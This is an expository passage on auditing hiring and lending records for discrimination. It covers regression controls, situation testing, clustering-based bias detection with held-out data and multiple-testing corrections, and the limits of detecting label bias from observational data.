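Here $a$ is 16.7%, $c$ is 26.7 points and $b$ is −10 points. The standard error of $b$ is about 5.2 points, so the gap is 1.94 standard errors wide, just short of the conventional 1.96. The test band explains none of the raw gap, because half of the men and half of the women are in the high band. (Analysts often prefer logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. It puts a woman's odds of an invitation at a little over half those of a man in the same band.)

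The single figure also averages a 15-point gap in the high band with a 5-point gap in the low one. An auditor can see the difference by adding a term for women in the high band. Without that term, a gap against women in one part of the record and a gap against men in another could cancel out.

If the auditor adds the interview rating as another column, $b$ drops to zero.

| What the auditor holds constant | Men invited | Women invited | Gap from the regression |
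|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Test band | 45% high, 15% low | 30% high, 10% low | 10 points |
| Interview rating | 50% of those rated strong | 50% of those rated strong | 0 |
| Test band and rating | 50% of those rated strong | 50% of those rated strong | 0 |

So the audit's conclusion depends entirely on whether the rating should be held constant. The arithmetic is the same as for the accounting job. But an outside body awards the certificate, while the rating is the opinion of the interviewers whose fairness is in doubt.

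An auditor who distrusts the ratings can use them as the regression's outcome instead. Interviewers rated 90% of men and 60% of women as strong in the high band, and 30% of men and 20% of women in the low band. The regression gives a gap of 20 points, or about four standard errors.

That still does not prove the interviewers were unfair. A regression can adjust only for what the employer recorded, and the men may have had more relevant project experience that nobody wrote down. Using too few controls can make a fair employer look biased, while using too many can hide real bias.

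### Finding the nearest men and women

Regression gives an average over the whole record, but a rejected applicant wants to know about her own case. Situation testing is a legal method for that purpose, in which investigators compare pairs of similar people who differ only in the protected trait. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, adapted it to stored decisions. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, set out the procedure in detail:

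1. Define a distance between any two candidates. For a category such as degree subject, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. For a number such as years of experience, it is the difference divided by the range in the data. The overall distance is the average over all the columns, leaving out sex.
2. For a given woman, find the $k$ women and the $k$ men closest to her.
3. Calculate the share of each set that the employer rejected, $p_w$ and $p_m$, and subtract to get the gap.
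4. Calculate the lower limit of the range of plausible gaps,

$$(p_w - p_m) - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_w(1-p_w) + p_m(1-p_m)}{k}}$$

5. Mark the case as potential discrimination if this limit is above the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, which is usually zero.

If the test band is the only column, a rejected woman in the high band is compared with neighbors from that band. With $k = 40$, and neighbors rejected at the band's rates for their sex, the employer rejected 28 of the 40 women and 22 of the 40 men. The gap is 15 points but the margin of error is 17.6, so the lower limit is below zero and the test does not flag her case. Flagging it would take at least 56 neighbors of each sex, and the band has only 50 women. A larger $k$ makes the result more certain but brings in people who resemble her less, and no value avoids both problems in a record of this size.

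Luong and colleagues also use the results to repair the data before training a model, by changing the decision on every record that the test marks as discriminated against. If the test misses most cases of discrimination, as it would here, the model will still learn from the cases it missed.

The method also depends on how the auditor chooses to define distance. According to *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024), Lenders and Calders later devised a way to learn the weight of each column from the data. The auditor then doesn't have to set the weights arbitrarily, but if they are learned from past decisions, a column that recruiters wrongly relied on may count heavily. Zhang, Wu and Wu, in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, instead use a causal model to decide which columns matter.

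### The Aspiring Minds regression

Salem and Gupta's study of Indian job seekers shows how easily an adjusted gap can be taken as a finding of bias. The data come from the testing company Aspiring Minds and consist of test scores, biographical details and employment outcomes (Aggarwal, Srikant and Nisar, 2016, *AMEO 2015*). Since everyone in the study was in a computer science field, Salem and Gupta used computer science test scores as a stand-in for how hireable people were. They ran a linear regression and found that women scored 16.95 points below men with all other attributes equal. Salem and colleagues say that average scores were similar for men and women, so the adjusted gap was a bias that an employer should correct.

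The inference is weak because the averages were not that similar. In the training data, women averaged 455.30 and men 478.05, a gap of 22.75 points, and the gap in the full dataset was only slightly smaller. The other columns account for about a quarter of the raw gap, leaving 16.95 points. That remainder is different from a penalty that appears between two groups who otherwise do equally well.

The bigger difficulty is that the test score is used both as evidence that women are equally able and as the evaluation suspected of bias. If the score measures ability fairly, the women in the data did somewhat worse than men with similar records, and there is nothing to correct. If it undervalues women, similar average scores cannot show that the two groups are equally able. In its *National Employability Report Engineers 2014* (2014), Aspiring Minds instead took its test score as the measure of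 merit, held it constant, and looked for other factors that influenced who got jobs. Salem and Gupta's regression includes no recruiters' decisions, so it cannot show that recruiters were biased.

The 16.95 points also include the effect of anything that affects scores, differs between men and women and is missing from the data. Gupta (2023), in *Bridging Algorithms, Law and Practice*, reports that the models explained 57% of the variation in men's scores and 63% in women's, which leaves room for such factors. Salem and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of women might be one reason for the gap, but having fewer women makes an estimate less precise without pushing it in either direction.

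They are right that a model trained on these data would score a woman below a man with the same record. They propose replacing each woman's score with a range above it. For a woman with the average score of 455, adding 16.95 points raises her score by about 4%, and the proportional increase is larger for lower scores. This correction would make sense if the test undervalues women. Otherwise it raises their scores for no reason, and the employer cannot tell from the regression which is true.

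### Controls that carry the bias themselves

The main criticism of conditional comparison is that a column may itself be a product of discrimination, so holding it constant hides the discrimination the auditor is looking for. Economists call such a column a bad control, and lawyers often call it a tainted variable. The interview rating is the most likely example in the record of 300.

Alvarez and Ruggieri extend the criticism to facts about a person's life. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and 7,048 in her account. An ordinary situation test would compare her with men who have similar figures. But Alvarez and Ruggieri, following the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, argue that if women earn less because they are women, these men are not her equals, because she probably had to do more to reach the same salary.

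Their method therefore builds her a male counterpart. The auditor writes equations for how sex affects salary and savings, calculates how far she is above or below the predictions for a woman, and applies the same differences to the predictions for a man. The counterpart earns 50,796 and has 13,852 in savings. The auditor then compares the women most like her with the men most like him.

In Alvarez and Ruggieri's experiments, this method found more cases of discrimination than ordinary situation testing. This is to be expected, because it compares women with men who are better off and whom a bank is less likely to reject. The result is only as reliable as the equations, and Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that these represent an agreed view of the problem, not necessarily the only or correct one. An employer and a rejected applicant may never agree on the equations for a hiring record.

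An economist could also reply that a bank needs to know whether a borrower can repay, and a salary of 35,000 affects that in the same way whatever caused it. Likewise, a woman who had fewer chances to learn accounting does know less accounting, even if that is unjust. This reply is reasonable for differences that arose before the person applied, but much less so for ones the employer created. Of the 20 high-band women whom interviewers did not rate as strong, 15 would have received that rating if interviewers had given it to women at the same rate as men. An employer cannot cite those missing ratings as evidence that the women were less qualified.

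Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, ran into the same problem in US census data on income, where he treated education, weekly hours and type of employer as merit. He reset the columns for sex, race and age to those of the advantaged group and corrected the decisions that changed. The impact ratio rose a lot, but not to the legal standard. Barach attributes the shortfall to information about the protected groups that remains in the merit columns. Those columns do carry such information, but so would any genuine qualification that one group has more often, and his test cannot distinguish a genuine qualification from a proxy for group membership.

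#### Irrelevant columns

A column that has nothing to do with the job can also distort the comparison, even if nobody discriminated in producing it. *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* (2022) tests measures of discrimination in several situations, including one with such a variable, which is related to the group but not to the outcome.

Suppose the record of 300 also has two columns for hobbies. All the women ticked both, as did ten of the men, five in each test band, and the other men ticked neither. The hobbies had no effect on anyone's invitation. If an auditor includes the hobbies in the distance, those ten men are the closest to every woman, whatever her band, because they match her on both hobbies and the other men match her on test band at most. If the ten were invited at the same rate as other men in their bands, the employer rejected 70% of them.

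It also rejected 70% of the high-band women, so the two useless columns make the real gap of 15 points disappear. In the low band, where it rejected 90% of the women and 85% of the men, the same columns widen the gap from 5 points to 20.

Regression handles this case better because it can give the hobbies a weight of zero. But if a column nearly duplicates sex, the regression cannot easily separate their effects. With a column that 95% of the men and 5% of the women ticked, the standard error of the gap would rise from about 5 points to 11, and a gap of 10 points would no longer be statistically distinguishable from zero.

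Recruiters may also have relied on a trait that is irrelevant to the job. In the firms whose recruiters liked applicants who shared their hobbies, an auditor who controlled for playing squash might find no gap between social groups, even though the sport does not make anyone a better consultant.

#### Holding constant only what predicts the job

The usual reply to these objections is to hold a column constant only if there is evidence that it predicts job performance. Some US courts require similar evidence when an employer ranks people by test score. Salem and colleagues cite a Sixth Circuit case in which the city of Columbus could not rank male and female candidates on a single list because it could not show that higher scores meant better work. The Second Circuit has suggested that the link to performance may need to be stronger when the test does more harm to a group.

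In *Decoding Gender Bias in Interviews*, Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2025) analyzed 60,000 mock interviews of software engineers on an online platform, where women's ratings for code quality were 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's. About half of that gap remained after they controlled for an automated measure of how well the code worked. An earlier version of the study (Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre, 2023) reports that this measure predicted how people later fared in the labor market. The study is better evidence than the regression on the record of 300 could provide, because its control did not come from the interviewers and predicted later success.

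Few employers have such a measure. Even if they do, a column may predict later ratings only because supervisors share the interviewers' prejudices, and the evidence would then seem to justify a biased control. An auditor of the 300 applicants could reasonably hold the test band constant if the employer can show that the test predicts good work. The interview rating should stay out until the employer has shown the same for it, and with no performance data it cannot. It is best to choose the controls, with a reason for each, before running any comparison, and to publish the gap with and without any disputed column.

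## The view that clustering should form the groups

Comparing selection rates and comparing similar candidates both require someone to choose the groups first. In the record of 300 applicants, the auditor compared men with women because the record had a column for sex. People who favor clustering would let an algorithm group the applicants by what is in their files, then look at how the employer treated each cluster.

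Salem and colleagues start by arguing that the usual groups are too broad. They doubt that Chinese, Indian and Filipino applicants face the same amount of bias, yet US hiring records usually count all of them as Asian. If interviewers undervalued only the Filipino applicants, the hiring rate for Asian applicants as a whole might hardly change.

Protected traits are also often missing. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note that people applying for jobs in fields dominated by the other sex may withhold their own sex for fear of discrimination. European Union data protection law restricts collecting data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on age or sex (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*,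 2025). An auditor could guess a missing trait from other columns, but Wang and colleagues warn that a weak proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is.

Unfair treatment may also affect people who belong to no listed group. Wilms, Sileno and Haned argue in *PEBAM* that decisions can be biased against people with a certain combination of features, which they call a profile. For example, recruiters might mark down people who took time off and then worked part-time. In *Whither Fair Clustering?*, Deepak P (2020) mentions a candidate who has no protected trait but should not lose many points for a career break after a failed startup. Searching every combination of recorded protected traits would not find these people.

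### How an algorithm forms clusters

The most widely used clustering algorithm is k-means. It treats each applicant as a point, with the numbers in their row as coordinates.

1. Choose the number of clusters, $k$, and pick $k$ applicants as starting centers.
2. Assign every applicant to the nearest center.
3. Move each center to the average of the applicants assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes cluster.

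The aim is to make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

$$\text{SSE} = \sum_{x} \min_{c} \lVert x - c \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ runs over the applicants, $c$ runs over the centers, and the bars stand for straight-line distance.

K-means can stop at a poor grouping if it starts from the wrong centers. For example, four applicants might cover every combination of 0 or 4 years of experience and having or lacking a certificate (coded 1 and 0). If the starting centers are the two applicants with no experience, k-means puts the certified pair in one cluster and the uncertified pair in the other, with an SSE of 16. Grouping the four by experience would give an SSE of 1. Analysts therefore usually run k-means from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest SSE.

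Distance also depends on units. Suppose Ana scored 60 on a test and earns \$50,000, Ben scored 95 and earns \$50,500, and Cal scored 61 and earns \$52,000. On the raw numbers, Ana is 501 units from Ben and 2,000 from Cal, so the algorithm would group her with Ben, because the differences in salary outweigh the 35-point difference in test scores. The usual fix is to subtract each column's average and divide by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 10 points and \$10,000, Ana is 3.5 units from Ben and 0.2 from Cal.

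Scaling each trait by its standard deviation gives rare yes-or-no traits more weight, because their standard deviations are small. After scaling, a difference on a trait that 1% of applicants have adds about 25 times as much to the squared distance as a difference on a trait that half of them have, so a few unusual hobbies could determine the clusters.

Many columns in a hiring record are categories, and nobody can average an economics degree with a law degree. Huang (1998), in *Extensions to the k-Means Algorithm for Clustering Large Data Sets*, proposed k-modes for such data. The distance between two applicants is the number of columns on which they differ, and a cluster's center is its mode, the most common value in each column. An applicant with an economics degree, a career gap and part-time work is therefore 2 away from a center with an economics degree, no gap and full-time work. For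 records with both kinds of column, Huang's k-prototypes adds the two distances:

$$d = d_{\text{numbers}} + \gamma \cdot d_{\text{categories}}$$

The auditor has to choose the weight $\gamma$, which sets how much a difference in degree subject counts relative to a difference in experience. Huang notes that the clusters k-modes produces depend on the starting modes and the order of the records, so sorting the same file by name instead of by date could change the clusters.

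#### How many clusters

The k-means algorithm always returns exactly $k$ clusters, whether or not the data contain any. Analysts commonly choose $k$ by plotting the sum of squared errors (SSE) for several values and looking for an elbow, the point after which extra clusters reduce the error only a little. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, objects that the curve has much the same shape for data with no clusters, and that rescaling an axis can move the elbow.

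Schubert prefers methods such as the variance ratio criterion, which dates from the 1970s:

$$\text{VRC} = \frac{(\text{SSE}_1 - \text{SSE}_k)/(k-1)}{\text{SSE}_k/(n-k)}$$

$\text{SSE}_1$ is the error with everyone in one cluster, and $n$ is the number of applicants. A high score means that the clusters are far apart compared with the spread inside them. This method can also mislead. Schubert tested it on evenly scattered points, which had no real clusters. The best score was at 9 clusters when the largest $k$ allowed was 10, and at 20 when the largest was 25. Even the best scores were poor, but an analyst who looked only at the chosen $k$ would miss that. Schubert concludes that cluster analysis has no optimal solution and is a way to explore data.

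### Comparing known groups inside each cluster

If the record includes protected traits, an auditor can cluster applicants by their qualifications, then compare men with women, or racial groups, within each cluster. This is a conditional comparison in which the algorithm determines who counts as similar. For the 300 applicants, clustering on the test band would reproduce the two bands, with their gaps of 15 and 5 points. The method becomes useful when a record has too many qualifications for exact matching.

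The fullest worked case comes from lending. In *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026) clustered 99,524 of the 2023 mortgage applications from the Chicago area. They scaled and used four columns: income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to debts) and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value). They left out the interest rate because lenders report it only for loans they grant, so including it would have removed every denied applicant. An auditor of hiring data should likewise leave out later job performance, which is recorded only for people who were hired.

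| Cluster | Applicants | Average income | Debt-to-income | Loan-to-value | Denied | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate income | 48,783 | \$95,000 | 41.7% | 88.8% | 17% | above 0.83 |
| Upper-middle income | 20,223 | \$225,000 | 31.4% | 80.5% | 10% | 0.82 |
| Heavy debt | 11,314 | \$80,000 | 63.6% | 70.0% | 79% | 0.65 |
| High equity | 15,680 | \$104,000 | 34.5% | 42.7% | 24% | 0.69 |
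| Affluent | 3,524 | \$519,000 | 30.6% | 75.4% | 11% | 0.82 |

Inside each cluster, they compared each racial group's approval rate with that of White applicants, and made similar comparisons by ethnicity and sex. They skipped any group with fewer than 30 members in the cluster. Of the 45 remaining pairs of cluster and group, they flagged 10 for an impact ratio below 0.8, all of them involving race.

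The most striking result is in the high-equity cluster, where lenders denied 44.8% of the 2,146 Black applicants and 20.3% of the White applicants, a ratio of 0.69 between their approval rates. The ratio across the whole dataset is 0.78, which understates the gap among people who owned much of their homes and had moderate debts. Rathod and colleagues had also searched the full dataset for common combinations of features that went with denial, but found only rules about high debt. They had required each rule to cover at least 10% of applications, and denied Black applicants make up only about 6%, so no rule about them could qualify.

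The ten flags don't all deserve the same weight, because Rathod and colleagues flagged groups by the ratio alone, without a significance test. Four of the ten groups have fewer than 50 members. The lowest ratio, 0.25, comes from 34 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants in the heavy-debt cluster. Lenders approved 2 of them and would have approved about 8 at the White approval rate. In the same cluster, lenders approved 15% of Black and 23% of White applicants. That 8-point gap gives a ratio of 0.65 because lenders approved so few applicants of any race.

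Chance cannot plausibly explain the 24-point gap in the high-equity cluster, but differences in credit scores or finances might. Lenders rely heavily on credit scores, which the data do not include. Rathod and colleagues state that the four financial features alone cannot explain the gap because both groups are in the same cluster, but the cluster is wide, and people in it can still differ a lot. In the full dataset, Black applicants earned \$99,000 on average and White applicants \$139,000, and part of that difference may remain inside the cluster. Before treating the gap as discrimination, an auditor should compare the groups' average income and debts within the cluster, or run a regression there.

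Rathod and colleagues also had to choose the number of clusters. They used the silhouette score, which compares each person's distance to their own cluster with their distance to the nearest other one. Two clusters scored best, but they judged anything below four too coarse and chose five, which scored best among the remaining options. The variance ratio, calculated from the errors they report, is highest for three clusters and higher for four than for five. Another equally reasonable rule would have produced different clusters and probably a different list of flags.

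#### When two algorithms disagree

Zhao and Chang (2020), in *LOGAN*, applied the same idea to software that detects toxic online comments. The software was right about 80.8% of comments that mentioned White people and 76.0% of those that mentioned Black people, a gap of 4.8 points. In one k-means cluster, the figures were 75.9% and 53.8%, a gap of 22 points.

They then built an algorithm, LOGAN, that accepts less similarity within clusters in exchange for larger gaps between groups. For race, its largest gap was nearly the same as the one k-means found. For gender, the largest gaps from the two algorithms were in opposite directions. In the k-means cluster, the software did worse on comments about men (70.2% against 82.8%), while in the LOGAN cluster it did much worse on comments about women (57.1% against 80.2%). Both gaps may be real, since they concern different comments, but an auditor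 who ran only one of the algorithms would have found only one of them. The largest of several gaps is also likely to be an overestimate.

A related problem arises for people near the edge of a cluster. Deepak P considers a pool in which most applicants have either no career break or a long one. Those with a medium-length break could end up in either cluster, and would then be compared with quite different people. Clustering the 300 applicants on the interview rating would also hide the gap between men and women, as the regression did.

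### Clustering to find people with bad results

Bias-aware clustering needs no protected traits. Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya (2021), in *Bias-Aware Hierarchical Clustering for detecting the discriminated groups of users*, developed it for recommendation systems, to find users whom the recommendations served badly. Holstege and colleagues adapted it to audit a Dutch agency's checks on student grants. For a hiring record, it works like this:

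1. Choose a bias metric, a number for each applicant that measures how badly the employer treated them. It could be 1 for a weak interview rating and 0 for any other.
2. Choose the columns that will determine the distance between applicants, and leave the bias metric out of them.
3. Put everyone in one cluster.
4. Of the clusters not yet tried, take the one in which the metric varies most, as measured by its standard deviation.
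5. Split it in two with k-means or k-modes.
6. Keep the split if both halves have at least a minimum number of people. Otherwise, leave the cluster whole.
7. Return to step 4 until there is no cluster left to try, or until a set number of rounds.

The published pseudocode of Holstege and colleagues also requires at least one half of a split to have an average metric no lower than the original cluster's. This is always true, because the cluster's average lies between the averages of its halves. In practice, then, the minimum size decides where the splitting stops.

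In step 4, the algorithm can also be late to reach a cluster where nearly everyone has a bad result. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no metric is largest when half of the people have a bad result, so it would be low for a cluster in which interviewers rated 95% of people weak.

The City of Amsterdam tried a version that includes the metric among the columns. Its staff wanted a method that would not require them to name the vulnerable groups for every algorithm the city uses. They added a column for an algorithm's errors and gave it extra weight, so that people with errors would tend to fall into the same cluster. Too much weight produces clusters of people who have only the errors in common. With hiring data, the clustering algorithm might put everyone rated weak in one cluster and everyone else in another. Holding out data would not catch this, because the clustering algorithm would use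 the held-out applicants' own ratings to place them.

#### A thousand applicants

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants. Interviewers rated 60% of the 300 with career gaps and part-time work as weak, compared with 30% of the other 700. The auditor does not know about this pattern and has no data on sex or race. The clustering measures the distance between applicants using career gap, part-time work and degree level.

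The auditor first sets aside a random fifth of the applicants and runs the algorithm on the other 800, with a minimum cluster size of 200. K-modes splits the 800 into 240 people whose most common values are "gap" and "part-time", and 560 whose most common values are "no gap" and "full-time". The algorithm next tries to split the 240, whose ratings vary more, but cannot make two groups of at least 200. It then tries the 560 and gets groups of 410 and 150. Since 150 is below the minimum, it leaves the 560 whole and ends with two clusters.

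The auditor assigns each of the 200 held-out applicants to the nearer mode, which gives groups of 60 and 140. Interviewers rated 36 of the 60 and 42 of the 140 as weak, so the overall rate of weak ratings is 78/200, or 0.39.

$$z = \frac{0.60 - 0.30}{\sqrt{0.39 \times 0.61 \times \left(\frac{1}{60}+\frac{1}{140}\right)}} = \frac{0.30}{0.075} \approx 4.0$$

Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 samples. Holstege and colleagues use a chi-square test for yes-or-no metrics. The chi-square statistic is the square of this z, so the test gives the same answer.

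#### Why the auditor holds data back

An auditor who skips the held-out fifth will often find bias that does not exist. If interviewers had rated each of the 1,000 applicants at random, with a 39% chance of "weak", and an algorithm sorted them into ten clusters of 100, the worst cluster would on average have about 46% rated weak, by luck. The auditor would test that cluster because it looked bad, but among new applicants of the same kind the rate would be about 39%.

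Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in which five clusters all had the same average treatment. They found substantial differences between the clusters in the data used to form them, but these disappeared in held-out data. They also recommend never using the held-out data to choose the clustering settings.

Holding data back does not solve the problem of running many tests. With ten fair clusters, the chance that at least one differs significantly from the rest is about 40%. Holstege and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten clusters, each p-value must be below 0.5%, which corresponds to a z of about 2.8. The correction is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. In their simulations, it kept false alarms to the intended 5% or less but made real differences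 harder to detect. The two clusters of 1,000 applicants need no correction, because comparing either one with the rest is the same test.

The test changes if the metric is a software score, such as the résumé scores in some hiring records. The software calculates scores from the same columns that form the clusters, so the clusters will tend to have different scores even when the label has no relation to those columns. Holstege and colleagues suggest a permutation test for auditors who want to ignore such differences. The auditor shuffles the labels among the applicants, retrains the model, measures the gap, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The real gap counts only if it is larger than nearly all of the gaps measured with shuffled labels.

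#### What the auditor asks next

A z of 4 makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but a cluster may have bad results for reasons that relate to the job. For example, a cluster with many weak ratings may contain many people who interviewed badly. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that methods that look for the worst-off group without demographic data may find a set of outliers instead of a disadvantaged community.

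Suppose the record also has a test band, which the auditor did not use for clustering. Two employers could have the same 60% and 30%:

| | Rated weak, employer A | Rated weak, employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap and part-time, low band | 168 of 240 (70%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Gap and part-time, high band | 12 of 60 (20%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Others, low band | 98 of 140 (70%) | 140 of 350 (40%) |
| Others, high band | 112 of 560 (20%) | 70 of 350 (20%) |
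| All with gap and part-time | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| All others | 210 of 700 (30%) | 210 of 700 (30%) |

At employer A, applicants with career gaps had low test scores more often, and interviewers treated them like other applicants with the same score. At employer B, applicants with career gaps did as well on the test as others but were twice as likely to get a weak rating in either score band. Bias-aware clustering cannot distinguish the two employers. The auditor has to compare the ratings of applicants with similar scores, and that comparison is only as good as the evidence that the test predicts performance.

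If the record looks like employer B's, the auditor should find out whether a few interviewers gave most of the weak ratings, what reasons they wrote down, and whether the job requires recent full-time work. US law does not list career gaps as a protected trait, so the auditor should also find out who the 300 people are, which the record may not show.

According to the OECD's *Higher-dimensional bias in a BERT-based disinformation classifier* (2024), a commission of six AI experts reviewed a bias detection tool's results for a disinformation classifier and judged the risk of proxy discrimination to be low. Algorithm Audit's *unsupervised bias detection*, an open-source package for bias-aware clustering, comes with advice to have experts review its results in this way.

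#### Clusters that move or disappear

The result for the 1,000 applicants also depends on which columns the auditor chooses. If the auditor had added degree subject, university and graduation honors, four columns about education would have outweighed the two about careers, because k-modes counts mismatches. The clusters would then probably have formed around education. If people with career gaps were spread evenly across those clusters, interviewers would have rated 39% of each cluster weak. The clusters would no longer have shown the largest disparity in the record, even though no applicant's data or rating had changed.

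Changing the seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) or the scaling can also change the clusters. An auditor should therefore choose several seeds and a few defensible sets of columns in advance, repeat the analysis with them, and report how often the same people end up in the worst cluster. A finding that appears in only one run of ten is weak evidence, even if it is significant in that run. The runs should all use the same 800 applicants, and the auditor should save the held-out fifth for one final test. Otherwise, the repeated runs would bring back the problem that the held-out data were meant to solve.

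Clustering can miss a small group even when every run produces the same clusters. Suppose 30 of the 700 other applicants have foreign degrees, and interviewers rated 27 of them (90%) weak. The cluster's overall rate is still 30%, and with a minimum size of 200 the algorithm could never separate them. If the auditor lowered the minimum to 20, the algorithm might produce dozens of clusters, each needing a stricter threshold, and the held-out fifth would contain only about six people with foreign degrees. An auditor who suspects that interviewers mistreated a group this small would do better to name it in advance and test it on all 1,000 applicants.

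## The view that a biased record cannot reveal its own bias

Every audit described so far relies on at least one column being accurate, and sceptics object that this column may be the biased one. A conditional comparison relies on the qualifications it holds equal. After bias-aware clustering, the auditor still has to check the weak ratings against something else, such as a test. Even a gap in selection rates suggests unfairness only if one assumes the groups were about equally suitable.

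Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) argue in *Systemic Discrimination* that anyone who studies discrimination has to decide what makes two people equally qualified, and that many researchers make this choice without saying so. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, which addresses the same difficulty in diagnoses, label biases are "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", because a difference between groups could be real or come from biased labels.

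### Two worlds, one table

In the record of 300 applicants, interviewers rated men as strong more often than women in both test bands. Suppose "strong" is meant to identify people who can do the job well.

In one possible world, interviewers underrate women. Men and women in the same test band are equally able, so 45 of the 50 high-band women and 15 of the 50 low-band women could do the job. The interviewers judge the men correctly but overlook one in three able women, perhaps because they mistake a quiet manner for a lack of ideas.

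In another possible world, the interviewers rate every applicant correctly. The job also requires experience running client projects, which the test does not cover, and fewer of the women who applied have it. The interviewers ask every applicant about this experience.

| | Able, if interviewers underrate women | Able, if interviewers are right | Rated strong in both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high band (100) | 90 | 90 | 90 |
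| Men, low band (100) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Women, high band (50) | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| Women, low band (50) | 15 | 10 | 10 |

The record contains only the last column, and in both worlds the employer invites half of the strong-rated applicants in each row. The two worlds therefore produce the same file, so any calculation gives the same answer in both. A test that correctly reported bias where interviewers overlook able women would also report it where every rating is right. More data would not help, since either world could produce a record of three million applicants with the same proportions.

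The difficulty is that there are more unknowns than equations. Let $r$ be the share of a group that interviewers rate strong, $a$ the share that is able, and $m$ the share of able people whom interviewers overlook. If they never rate an unable person as strong, then

$$r = a(1-m)$$

For high-band women, $r$ is 0.6. That fits $a = 0.9$ with $m = 1/3$, $a = 0.6$ with $m = 0$, and $a = 1$ with $m = 0.4$. In the last case, the women are more able than the men.

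An auditor can determine how much of the gap in ratings is bias only by adding an assumption. If men and women in the same band are equally able, the whole gap is bias. If interviewers overlook able men and able women equally often, the whole gap is a difference in ability. Both assumptions sound reasonable, but nobody can check either one using this record. Outcome tests and experiments are attempts to supply the missing fact from outside the record.

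Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, ran into the same ambiguity with 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as correct by definition, which ruled out label bias. They then trained a model on the application documents and changed names, pronouns and other signs of the applicant's sex. The model scored the female versions 0.64 points (±0.56) higher than the male ones. The gap almost disappeared with a model given more information about the applicants. They attribute the gap to the first model lacking some relevant facts and using signs of sex in their place.

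They suggest that the same thing could have happened at Amazon, where the penalty on the word "women's" may have come from a job-related feature that differed between men and women and that the models could not use. The 0.64 points are barely distinguishable from zero, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

### Explanations that the record can rule out

The sceptics' argument does not mean that every explanation fits every record. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, imagine a fair world behind the data and a process that distorts it by changing some people's labels. They assume that the chance of a change depends only on a person's group and true label. One of their invented datasets has 63 men and 37 women:

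| Degree | Men with the favorable label | Women with the favorable label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| PhD | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |

At every level, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. The data are therefore consistent with men and women with the same degree being equally deserving, but a third of the deserving women not receiving the label.

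They do not fit a world in which the same share of all men and all women deserve it. No man with a bachelor's degree has the label and every man with a PhD does, so the process cannot have changed any man's label, and 71% of the men deserve it. Two-thirds of the women with PhDs kept the label, so the process spared at least two-thirds of the deserving women. Since 10 women have it, at most 15 of the 37 (41%) can deserve it. (With so few women, this holds only if the small counts reflect the true rates.)

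The same reasoning rules out one explanation for the record of 300, that interviewers judged the women correctly and overrated men who were no abler than the women. If that were true, 60% of the high-band men and 20% of the low-band men would be able. To produce the recorded ratings, interviewers would have had to pass three in four of the unable men in the high band but only one in eight in the low band. This contradicts the assumption that the error rate is the same in both bands. An auditor who drops that assumption can no longer rule out the explanation.

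The data always fit the explanation that the labels are all correct and the groups differ. Favier and colleagues also show that if any distortion fits the data, many do, and that nobody can choose between them without further information.

### When a clean result is the worst case

Comparing men and women with the same rating showed no gap in the record of 300. But if interviewers underrate women, 60 women in the record are able, and the employer invited 20 of them (33%), compared with 60 of the 120 able men (50%). The comparison does not show this gap because the decisions followed the biased ratings exactly.

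Now suppose a recruiter suspects the interviewers of bias and invites 30 of the 40 strong-rated women instead of 20. Able women and able men then have the same 50% chance of an invitation. But among strong-rated candidates, 75% of the women and 50% of the men are invited, so an auditor who compares candidates with the same rating reports discrimination against men. The employer fails the audit because it corrected for its interviewers' bias, though it would have passed if it had followed their ratings exactly.

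Bohren and colleagues describe a similar reversal in a hypothetical clinic, where a nurse writes up each patient's history and a physician uses the notes to recommend cancer screening. When the notes are identical, the physician recommends screening slightly more often for Black patients. When patients give the nurse identical histories, the physician recommends it slightly less often for Black patients, because the nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious terms. Among patients who have cancer, Black patients are much less likely to get the recommendation, partly because fewer of them know their family's medical history. All three findings are correct because each compares patients who are alike in a different respect.

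Economists use the term direct discrimination for the gap that remains between groups when everything the decision-maker saw is the same. Systemic discrimination is the part of the gap that arises through other decisions. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey, applies this distinction to hiring. A researcher who has only the evaluations and the hiring decisions may be able to rule out direct discrimination by the hiring manager, but not discrimination in the process as a whole.

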